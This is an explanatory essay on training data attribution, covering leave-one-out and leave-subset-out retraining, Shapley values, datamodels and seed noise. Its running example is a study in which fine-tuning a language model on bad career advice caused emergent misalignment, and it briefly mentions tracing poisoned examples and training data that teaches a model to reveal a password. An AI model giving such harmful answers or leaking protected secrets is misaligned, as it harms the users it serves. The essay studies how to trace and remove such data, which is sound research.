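# Leave-subset-out retraining as ground truth for training data attribution

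## What training data attribution estimates and why retraining is the reference

Training data attribution estimates how much each piece of a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. Researchers use it to find mislabeled or poisoned examples, choose data for later models, put a price on data, and work out where an unwanted behavior came from. Its best-known tool, the influence function, began in robust statistics in the 1970s. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) trace the tool's revival in deep learning to Koh and Liang (2017).

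In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An automated judge classed about 45% of its answers as misaligned. The attribution problem here is to find which of the 5,900 examples were responsible.

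A group of training examples is responsible for part of the 45% if the same training without them would have produced a lower figure. Reading the examples does not help much in finding such a group, because all of them are bad advice. Inspecting the existing model does not settle the question either, because the question is about a model nobody has trained. Attribution methods estimate how that missing model would behave, and the direct way to check their estimates is to train it.

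### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written $\theta$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, on a collection of examples called the training set. The loss on a passage is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

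One training step takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters a little. In the simplest version, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use as their basic case, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Paulo and colleagues went through their examples once in batches of 16, which comes to about 370 steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some point in the run.

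The training was fine-tuning, in which a model already pretrained on a huge body of text is trained further on a small, specific dataset. Every run involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models.

The formula shows that leaving out $z_i$ slightly changes the parameters after the step that would have included it. The run then evaluates every later gradient at a different $\theta$, so the difference carries through all the remaining steps and may shrink or grow. Subtracting the example's gradient at the end therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of leaving it out. An attribution method has to follow this process, approximate it, or make assumptions that let it ignore the process.

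### The readout of a subset

Attributing a model's behavior to its training data requires measuring that behavior as a number. The query is the input, or set of inputs, whose output is being explained. The readout is the number measured on the trained model for that query. Often the query is a single passage and the readout is the model's loss on it. Paulo and colleagues used a query of 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 9, and the readout was the share of answers that scored below 3.

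Let $D$ be the full training set, with $n$ examples, and let $S$ be any subset of it. In a notation adapted from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, $f(S)$ is the readout of a model trained on $S$, with the query and the training procedure held fixed. (It varies with the seed, so $f(S)$ often stands for an average over several runs.) In the career-advice case $f(D)$ is about 45%. The contribution of a group of examples $R$ is then

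$$f(D) - f(D \setminus R)$$

where $D \setminus R$ is the training set with $R$ taken out. Leave-one-out retraining measures this difference when $R$ is a single example, and leave-subset-out retraining measures it when $R$ is a larger set.

An attribution method tries to get at these differences more cheaply. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define such a method as a function that gives each training example a number $\tau_i$, its attribution score, for its importance to the readout. To get from single examples to groups, they add the scores up:

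$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

The additive prediction for the contribution of a group $R$ is the sum of the scores in $R$, and it ranks subsets by the readout they should produce. Suppose three examples have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05 percentage points of misalignment. Removing all three should then lower the misalignment rate by 0.25 points. The negative score means that including that example in training lowers the rate. Nearly all methods are additive, either by design or because of their approximations, but training does not guarantee that the effects of examples add.

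### Text that supports an answer and text that produced it

In research on language models, "attribution" can also mean something closer to citation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two meanings. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports an output. Contributive attribution finds training data that changed the model, judged by comparison with a model trained without that data.

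Their running example is a model that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy page with the same figure corroborates that answer from any model, whether or not the page was in the training set. Whether the page contributed to the answer depends on this model's training. The choice of readout also matters. If the model trained without the page answered "3,475,000 meters", its loss on the original wording might be quite different even though the fact was the same.

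Corroborative matching is fast. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes about four and a half seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for exact matches with a model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matches as causes of the output.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much the two kinds of attribution differ. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages, then searched those passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. They ran one search with BM25, a classical keyword-matching method, and another with TrackStar, their own gradient-based attribution method. BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, with such a passage in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, against 51.5% for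 TrackStar. Next they gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar did better on this test, with its passages raising the probability by 2.11% on average, against 0.83% for BM25's.

One of their prompts asks in which city Alemayehu Shumye died, and the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage is a biography of a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu, and it does not say where Shumye died. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned nothing about the person and its answer is a guess based on the name.

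Resemblance can be misleading in the same way. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a search for training examples whose internal representations were similar to the query's with LoGRA, an existing gradient-based method. A language model rated the similar examples as more relevant to the query, at 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But an extra training step on them raised the probability of the target answer only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's examples.

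However, the extra step is a proxy for the original question, which was about withholding a passage from the start of training. It instead shows the model the passage once more at the end.

### Why retraining is the reference

In another example, the model is asked where Cadillac was founded and answers Detroit. The passage TrackStar ranks highest is an advertisement for a podcast about comics and gaming. Chang and colleagues consider this result noise, and they are probably right. But the professor's biography was also off topic, and they saw a plausible mechanism for its influence. Reading the passages isn't enough to tell a surprising influence from a mistake by the method, but training without each passage could be, given enough runs to detect such a small effect.

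Park and colleagues argue that a useful attribution method should predict the outcome of training on different data. They call manual inspection of top-ranked examples subjective and unreliable. Another common test is whether attribution scores help with a separate task, such as finding mislabeled data, but the result depends heavily on the details of that task.

Retraining is the reference because it carries out the intervention whose effect the estimators only predict. A set of scores implies a value for $f(D) - f(D \setminus R)$, and retraining without $R$ measures the actual difference. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes complete retraining, such as leave-one-out, as a common ground truth for evaluating other methods. Retraining is ground truth only for the effect of removing $R$ under a fixed training procedure,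 query and readout, and a single run can mislead because of seed noise.

Paulo and colleagues checked their scores this way. When they removed the highest-scoring fifth of the examples and retrained, the misalignment rate fell from 45% to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth instead raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. They trained twelve models for each condition, using four initializations and three data orders, so these differences don't depend on a single run.

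### What exact retraining costs

Attribution methods estimate the effect of removing training examples because measuring it by retraining usually takes too many runs. Leave-one-out retraining needs one run per example, plus a run on the full data. For the career-advice set, that means 5,901 fine-tuning runs, or 70,812 with twelve seeds each. Li and colleagues did carry out leave-one-out retraining, but on a deliberately small scale. They trained GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, on 1,024 passages and removed 50 randomly chosen passages one at a time, repeating each removal with 50 seeds. With the full-data runs, this took 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 passages in the same way would have taken 51,250.

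Shapley values are far worse. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took the idea from game theory, where it divides a joint reward fairly among players, and applied it to the problem of paying people for their data. Instead of removing example $i$ from the full set only, the Shapley value averages the effect of adding it to every possible subset of the other examples:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

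The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of each size, so every size gets equal weight. Unlike leave-one-out effects, these values always add up to $f(D) - f(\emptyset)$, the whole difference that the training set makes. Computing them requires a run for every subset, or $2^n$ runs, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*. Twenty examples require more than a million runs, and for 5,900 examples the number of runs has 1,777 digits.

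Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples. For each order, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once further additions hardly change the model's performance. They still need many orders, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes the resulting values as highly unstable when training itself is random.

Checking a set of scores takes much less compute than measuring every effect. One trains a model on each of a sample of random subsets, then compares the readouts with the additive predictions. The usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough for it, and Quirke and colleagues used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 to compare four methods. The same models can be reused for any number of queries, since a new query only requires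 another readout. A few hundred runs are practical for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one, which Chang and colleagues note is expensive to do even once.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, sort most attribution methods into retraining-based and gradient-based ones. The gradient-based group splits again by how much of the training run a method uses, which gives three families. Regression methods start by retraining many models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a dataset, at 17 seconds each, and fitted a linear function that predicts the readout from which examples were in the training set. Influence functions and TRAK avoid most of that computation by using gradients from one or a handful of finished models to estimate how the readout would respond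 to a change in the data. Methods that differentiate through training, such as MAGIC, follow the effect of each example from the step where it enters the run to the final readout, which requires control over the run or at least a record of it.

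## Single examples or groups, average runs or one particular run

The difference $f(D) - f(D \setminus R)$ depends on how many examples $R$ contains, and on what happens to the random choices in training when $R$ is missing. Let $f(S, s)$ be the readout of a model trained on $S$ with seed $s$. The expected readout $\bar f(S)$ is the average of $f(S, s)$ over seeds. "What if this data had been missing?" can then refer to any of these quantities:

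| Quantity | Definition | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect on the expected readout | $\bar f(D) - \bar f(D \setminus \{i\})$ | Should we delete this example before training the next model? |
| Leave-subset-out effect on the expected readout | $\bar f(D) - \bar f(D \setminus R)$ | Does this dataset tend to make models sycophantic? |
| Effect in one particular run | $f(D, s) - f(D \setminus R, s)$ | Did this data cause the deployed model's bad answer? |
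| Removal from one update step | $f(D, s) - f(D^{-(i,t)}, s)$ | Was step $t$ a good time to show the model this example? |

Here $D^{-(i,t)}$ is the full dataset with example $i$ left out of only the update at step $t$. A score can be exactly right for one of these quantities and badly wrong for another.

### Two examples that each suffice

Suppose two training examples, $a$ and $b$, each teach a model to reveal a password, and either one is enough. The readout is 1 if the model reveals the password and 0 if it doesn't:

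$$f(D) = f(D \setminus \{a\}) = f(D \setminus \{b\}) = 1, \qquad f(D \setminus \{a, b\}) = 0$$

Removing either example alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both eliminates the behavior, an effect of 1, but the leave-one-out effects sum to 0. No other additive scores fit all three removals, because the single removals require $\tau_a = \tau_b = 0$ and the joint removal requires $\tau_a + \tau_b = 1$. If the behavior instead needs both examples, the sum is too large. Each example then has a leave-one-out effect of 1, so the sum is twice the effect of removing the pair.

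The zeros are correct as leave-one-out effects, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that $a$ and $b$ had nothing to do with the behavior. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the problem this creates for royalties. If two copyright owners have nearly identical data, both get leave-one-out scores near zero, so neither would be paid even though the model depends on their data.

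Redundancy can make leave-one-out scores useless for a whole dataset. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) considers data that falls into clusters, where one example is enough for a model to handle its whole cluster. If every cluster has at least two examples, every leave-one-out effect is zero and any ranking by it is arbitrary. Shapley values split the credit instead. When examples arrive in random order, only the first from each cluster makes a difference, and each of the cluster's $m$ examples is equally likely to be first, so each gets $1/m$ of the cluster's value. For $a$ and $b$ that is one half each, which gives the right total for the pair but wrongly predicts that removing $a$ alone would halve the readout. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a toy dataset of eight points in which only the point with a cluster to itself has a nonzero leave-one-out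 effect.

The same thing happens when $R$ is a group but similar examples remain outside it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* with a model that classifies shapes. A model retrained without two particular circles and one star still classifies those circles correctly, because the training set has plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior. The reference model for unlearning is trained without any example of the behavior, though they acknowledge that it may be impossible in practice to list every such example.

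The career-advice data is probably redundant in this way. Misalignment fell only modestly when Paulo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring fifth, but the remaining four-fifths were all bad advice too. The removed examples might still have produced much more of the misalignment on their own than the drop suggests.

### The learning algorithm and the individual model

Suppose a method predicts a readout $\hat f(S)$ for training on $S$. Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error into two parts:

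$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f(S) - f(S,s))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S) - \bar f(S)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_s\big[(f(S,s) - \bar f(S))^2\big]$$

They call the first term the reducible error, because a better method can shrink it to zero by predicting the average over seeds. The second term, the irreducible error, is the variance of the readout between seeds, which no method can change. If models trained on $S$ have misalignment rates that average 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points, even a method that predicts this average exactly will typically miss the rate of any one model by about 3 points.

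Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that methods of this kind describe a learning algorithm. They can be used to predict the average effect of training a new model without certain data, but not to determine what the data did to an existing model. To study an individual model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, so the readout depends only on the data and the irreducible error is zero. Their method, MAGIC, estimates effects in this setting.

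A perfect method for individual models would also give the average effect, because one could apply it to many seeds and average the results. However, the average effect does not determine the effect on an individual model. If removing $R$ raises the readout by 5 points under one seed and lowers it by 5 under another, the average effect is zero, which is wrong for both models. Zero is still the useful answer for someone choosing data for the next model, because the next run will have a new seed.

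The idea of one particular run is partly a matter of convention. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that even if we treat the existing model as fixed, the model trained without the data is still ambiguous. Reusing the seed selects one of the possible models, which is a natural choice if the rest of the run stays the same, but less so if deleting an example moves all the later ones into different batches.

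### Leaving an example out of one update

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out removes an example from a single update and keeps the rest of the run's data and random choices the same. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, credit the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019). The altered run matches the original until step $t$, skips the example's gradient there, and then continues through the same batches. If training uses each example only once, this is the same as leaving the example out of that particular run. If training goes through the data several times, the example can still affect the model through its other updates.

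Timing matters for this quantity because two identical examples can have different effects if the model sees them at different steps (*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, 2024). Influence functions computed from the final model necessarily give both examples the same score. Scores from other estimators can depend heavily on order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of two training images of the same class. One image got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

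Even a replay with every random choice fixed may not be exact, because of rounding and because some GPU operations are not deterministic. Deng and colleagues found the resulting error to be relatively small.

### Single-example effects are small beside seed noise

Leave-one-out retraining usually has to detect a small effect in noisy readouts, which is a large part of the case for removing groups instead. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two conditions at the 5% significance level requires about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs per condition, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If an example's effect is a tenth of $\sigma$, that means 1,600 runs with the example and 1,600 without it. Removing ten such examples together would require only 16 runs per condition if their effects add up.

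In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues measured the problem on small image classifiers trained on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs. They removed each training image in turn and tested whether the change in loss on each test image could be distinguished from the noise. When the initial weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487, so the initial weights were the larger source of noise. The 0.692 average suggests that the test was not perfectly calibrated, because a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if no image had any effect. The test's samples also included five checkpoints from each run, which are not independent. The comparison between settings is therefore more informative than any single value.

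They did find some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, but these were rare. They recommended relying on attribution only for such pairs. They also found no correlation between the average scores from several estimators, including influence functions, and the average effects of real retraining.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, interpret this kind of result differently. They argue that removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of readouts over seeds, so a handful of retrained models measures the shift poorly. Even a good estimator would then correlate badly with the measurement. In their own small experiments, common estimators approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. I think their explanation is plausible for much of the earlier evidence. A weak correlation alone can't show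 whether the estimator or the reference is at fault, but repeating the comparison with more runs or larger removals can.

They also show that an average can hide an effect. In a toy regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a neighboring point shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they picked out examples whose removal should reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining without those examples had that effect.

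Panda and colleagues give an example in which two data points have the same average effect on accuracy, but which one to delete depends on how many models will be trained. Removing the first point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. Someone who plans to train once and wants a reliable gain should delete the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish runs with the data from runs without it.

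Measuring that directly would take hundreds of runs, so their method estimates it from gradients collected during one. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the method's scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, an existing gradient-based method. Stable scores can still be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues called one of the estimators they tested overconfident because its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for real retraining.

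### Comparing models that saw an example with models that did not

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to measure single-example effects without a separate set of runs for each example. Measuring every leave-one-out effect on accuracy to within a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example $i$, they compared the models whose subset $S_k$ contained it with those whose subset did not:

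$$\hat\tau_i = \operatorname{mean}_{k:\, i \in S_k} f(S_k) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{k:\, i \notin S_k} f(S_k)$$

Every model contributes to the estimate for every example. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained with any given example and 1,200 without it, and the other differences between their subsets tend to average out. Feldman and Zhang's error bound gives the estimate a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. Datamodels use the same kind of runs.

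Some single training examples have large effects. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 1,015 in the smaller CIFAR-100. Most of the affected ImageNet test images had only one training image with an effect that large. These test images were typically unusual and had a close visual match among the training images. The strongest effects nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same set.

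Removing all the influential training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs together and retraining, with 100 runs per condition, lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Seed noise is thus a serious problem for typical examples, but much less so for the only example of something rare.

Unlike leave-one-out retraining, the estimator averages an example's effect over random subsets of the data. In the password case, $a$ makes a difference only when the subset lacks $b$, which happens about 30% of the time, so its score is about 0.3 instead of the 0 that leave-one-out gives. This reveals some of the redundancy, but the two scores add up to only 0.6. With ten interchangeable examples, each would score $0.3^9$, or about 0.00002, which is too small to detect in any realistic number of runs.

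### One passage in a pretraining run

In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), Speck and Shepard measured the effect of a single passage on particular pretraining runs. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch 32 times, under four conditions with eight seeds each. At step 200 of 9,536, three conditions replaced one row of a 256-row batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was either prose about a real person whose name appeared four times in the training data, similar prose about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth condition left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed were identical up to that step and deterministic afterwards.

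Fifty steps later, the models had learned the prose. Speck and Shepard compared the two prose conditions on each passage, which cancels the effect of the surrounding text that models in both conditions had seen. Models that had seen the passage about the invented person had a loss on it 0.039 nats (natural-log units) lower than models in the other condition. The difference for the passage about the real person was 0.044 nats. Both differences correspond to roughly 4% more probability per token, and both appeared in all eight seeds.

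By the end of training, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the invented person, because the experiment could reliably detect a final difference as small as 0.025 nats, well below the earlier effect. For the real person, the detection threshold was 0.079 nats, so the original effect could have persisted unnoticed.

The passage's row nevertheless changed the final weights. The distance between the weights of an altered run and those of its unaltered twin was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. But the models behaved much more alike than this distance suggests. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how much the loss rose. The rise between an altered run and its twin was only 3% of the rise between runs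 with different seeds. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of what an example taught the model.

The experiment covers one model size, one early exposure and one pair of prose passages, and its measurements of learning and forgetting were exploratory. An example that recurs or comes near the end of training could have a more lasting effect. Still, the effect was clear early on but not at the end of training, so even when a model learns a passage, there may be very little effect left for an attribution score to measure in the finished model.

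### What takes the place of the removed data

Removing data can also change the length of the run or the mix of the remaining data. Deleting a fifth of the career-advice examples would shorten training from about 370 steps to 295. An experimenter can accept the shorter run, or keep the same batches and give the removed examples zero weight, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. This preserves the order and number of steps but removes part of some updates. Substituting other data, as Speck and Shepard did, keeps the updates full but adds the effect of the substitute. Each rule defines a different counterfactual, so experimenters need to state which one they used.

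A control that removes the same amount of data at random helps separate the effect of particular examples from the effect of having less data. Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images that models had memorized most, meaning images the models were much less likely to label correctly without training on them. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random.

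## Datamodels: learning the effect of data from many retrained models

Feldman and Zhang estimated each example's effect separately, as a difference between two averages. A datamodel uses the same kind of training runs but estimates all the effects together, by fitting a regression that predicts the readout $f(S)$ from which training examples are in $S$. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with image classifiers.

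### The regression

The procedure starts with a sampling fraction, say one half. The experimenter draws a random half of the training set, trains a model on it from scratch and records the readout. Repeating this $m$ times gives $m$ subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each with its readout. A linear regression then chooses one weight $\tau_i$ per training example, and a constant $\tau_0$, to minimize

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big( \tau_0 + \sum_{i \in S_k} \tau_i - f(S_k) \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\tau_i|$$

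The regression's inputs record which examples each subset contained, but not the contents of those examples. The weights are attribution scores, and the fitted function adds the weights of the included examples to a constant. The last term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Its strength $\lambda$ is chosen using models held out of the fit. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 trained models predicted the outputs of new models less accurately than penalized datamodels fitted to 10,000.

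Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They measured the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They trained 1.5 million models on random subsets containing 10% of the training data, 750,000 on 20% subsets, 300,000 on 50% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. Each query needs its own datamodel, with 50,000 weights.

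To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets, trained 100 models on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This correlation is partly high because it pools many test images, some of which have larger margins than others regardless of the subset. However, the strong linear relation also held within each of three randomly chosen images plotted separately.

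The weights also predicted the effects of training on subsets unlike those used to fit them. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 deliberately chosen images from the full training set, in some cases enough to flip a prediction, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs.

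### What a weight measures

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out what the regression converges to. They assume that each example enters the training set independently with probability $p$, which for a large dataset is nearly the same as drawing a fixed fraction. With unlimited runs and no penalty, the weight is the example's average effect over random training sets:

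$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

Feldman and Zhang's difference of averages converges to the same quantity, but Ilyas and colleagues found that, with a limited number of runs, it predicted readouts much less well than their datamodels did.

The password example, where either $a$ or $b$ is enough, shows how this differs from a leave-one-out effect. At $p = 0.5$, half of the training sets lack $b$, and only in those does $a$ make a difference. The weight of $a$ is therefore 0.5, as is the weight of $b$, although each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The constant comes out at 0.25:

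| Training set contains | Actual readout | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, and no other linear function has a smaller average squared error. The fit accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the readout. It correctly predicts that removing both examples lowers the readout by 1, but it also predicts that removing only one lowers it by 0.5, when in fact the readout doesn't change.

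The value 0.5 depends on the sampling fraction $p$. Each of two interchangeable examples has weight $1-p$. If the behavior needs both examples, each has weight $p$, because $a$ matters only when $b$ is present.

| Weight of | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p \to 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two interchangeable examples | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One of ten interchangeable examples | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0 |
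| One of two examples that are both needed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the leave-one-out effect. At $p = 0.5$, the interchangeable pair and the jointly needed pair have identical weights, so we cannot tell from the weights whether the examples substitute for each other or depend on each other. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, treat an example's average effect as a curve over $p$ and point out that the Shapley value is the curve's average height from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$.

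Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Nearly all large training sets contain plenty of similar photographs, so no single training image receives much weight. Smaller training sets sometimes lack most of these photographs, which lets the regression detect the group's effect and divide it among the members. But if the classification of an unusual photograph depends on two or three training images, small training sets almost always lack them, and the regression tends to spread the variation over a broad group instead.

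Predicting the effect of deleting a few examples from a full dataset calls for $p$ near 1, but at $p = 0.99$ only one model in a hundred lacks a given example. Estimating a weight to the same precision then takes roughly 25 times as many models as at $p = 0.5$.

### Why a linear fit can work

It is surprising that a linear function predicts the result of training a neural network, which takes hundreds of nonlinear steps. But the function only has to be linear in which examples are present. Saunshi and colleagues analyze this by splitting the readout into the effects of single examples, pairs, triples and so on. Let $x_i$ be 1 if $S$ contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and rescale it to $\phi_i = (x_i - p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Any readout can then be written as

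$$f(S) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i \phi_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, \phi_i \phi_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk}\, \phi_i \phi_j \phi_k + \cdots$$

This is a version of harmonic analysis, with products of $\phi$'s in place of waves. The terms are uncorrelated over random training sets, so the best linear fit keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. In the password example at $p = 0.5$, the fit drops one term, with coefficient $-1/4$, which causes the errors of 0.25.

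A linear fit therefore works if the interaction terms are small, and Saunshi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Take a random training set $S$ and make a second one, $S'$, by redrawing each example's membership with probability $1-\rho$. If $B_k$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the $k$-example terms, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(S) f(S')] = \sum_k B_k\, \rho^k$$

Interactions among many examples contribute little to this average, because $\rho^k$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. So if models trained on $S$ and $S'$ still behave alike after most memberships have changed, most of the readout must lie in the constant and the single-example terms. Dividing the average by $\mathbb{E}[f(S)^2]$ gives a quantity $\bar h(\rho)$, called the normalized noise stability, which limits the share that a linear fit can miss:

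$$\frac{\sum_{k \ge 2} B_k}{\sum_{k \ge 0} B_k} \le \frac{1 - \bar h(\rho)}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that neural networks have high noise stability is based on intuition and experiment. Intuitively, two large training sets that share many examples should produce models that behave similarly on test data.

Saunshi and colleagues estimated the missed share for 1,000 test examples and found it below 10% for almost half of them. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it sounds, because the denominator of the missed share includes $B_0$, the square of the average readout. If a test image has a large margin whatever the training set, the missed share is tiny even when interactions cause all the variation in the margin. In the password example, the missed share is one-twelfth, also below 10%, although the linear fit leaves a third of the variance unexplained.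 Including $B_0$ probably also contributes to their finding that the fit is best where models are confidently right or confidently wrong.

Their estimation method fits a polynomial in $\rho$ to the measured averages, and the number of models it needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set. Before doing the training runs needed to fit a linear datamodel, an experimenter could use this method to find out whether any linear datamodel would fit well.

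### Thresholds and saturation

Linear prediction fails badly when a behavior depends on a threshold. Suppose a test image has eleven close relatives in the training set, and models classify it correctly if they trained on more than half of them. Removing any six from the full set makes the model misclassify the image. With $p = 0.9$, a single relative makes a difference only if exactly five of the other ten are present, which happens about 0.15% of the time, so its weight is about 0.0015. Six such weights predict a total drop of less than 0.01, but the real drop is 1. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for thresholds like this, with $p$ above one half, the real effect can exceed the sum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

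Choosing a different readout sometimes removes the problem. Suppose a model trained on neither of two examples has log-odds of −2 of giving some answer, and each example adds 4. The probability of the answer is then 12% with neither example, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing one of the two lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 88. The log-odds fall by 4 when one is removed and by 8 when both are, so the two examples' effects add exactly.

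Like log-odds, the margin used by Ilyas and colleagues keeps growing as the probability approaches 1. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may account for much of the linearity in the original experiments. Rates, such as the share of misaligned answers, flatten near 0% and 100%, as probabilities do.

### Interactions between groups of data

An obvious remedy is to add interaction terms to the regression, but their number grows very fast. With 24 groups of training data there are 276 pairs, 2,024 triples and 16.8 million possible training sets. Heidari and colleagues keep interactions of every order but restrict their form. The simpler of their two main versions predicts the readout as a sum of $R$ products over the $d$ groups:

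$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} x_j)$$

This version has only $2dR$ numbers to fit. A behavior that needs all 24 groups at once can be written as a single product, $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{24}$. Redundancy is also compact to write. The password example is $1 - (1-x_a)(1-x_b)$, a sum of two products. The other version multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

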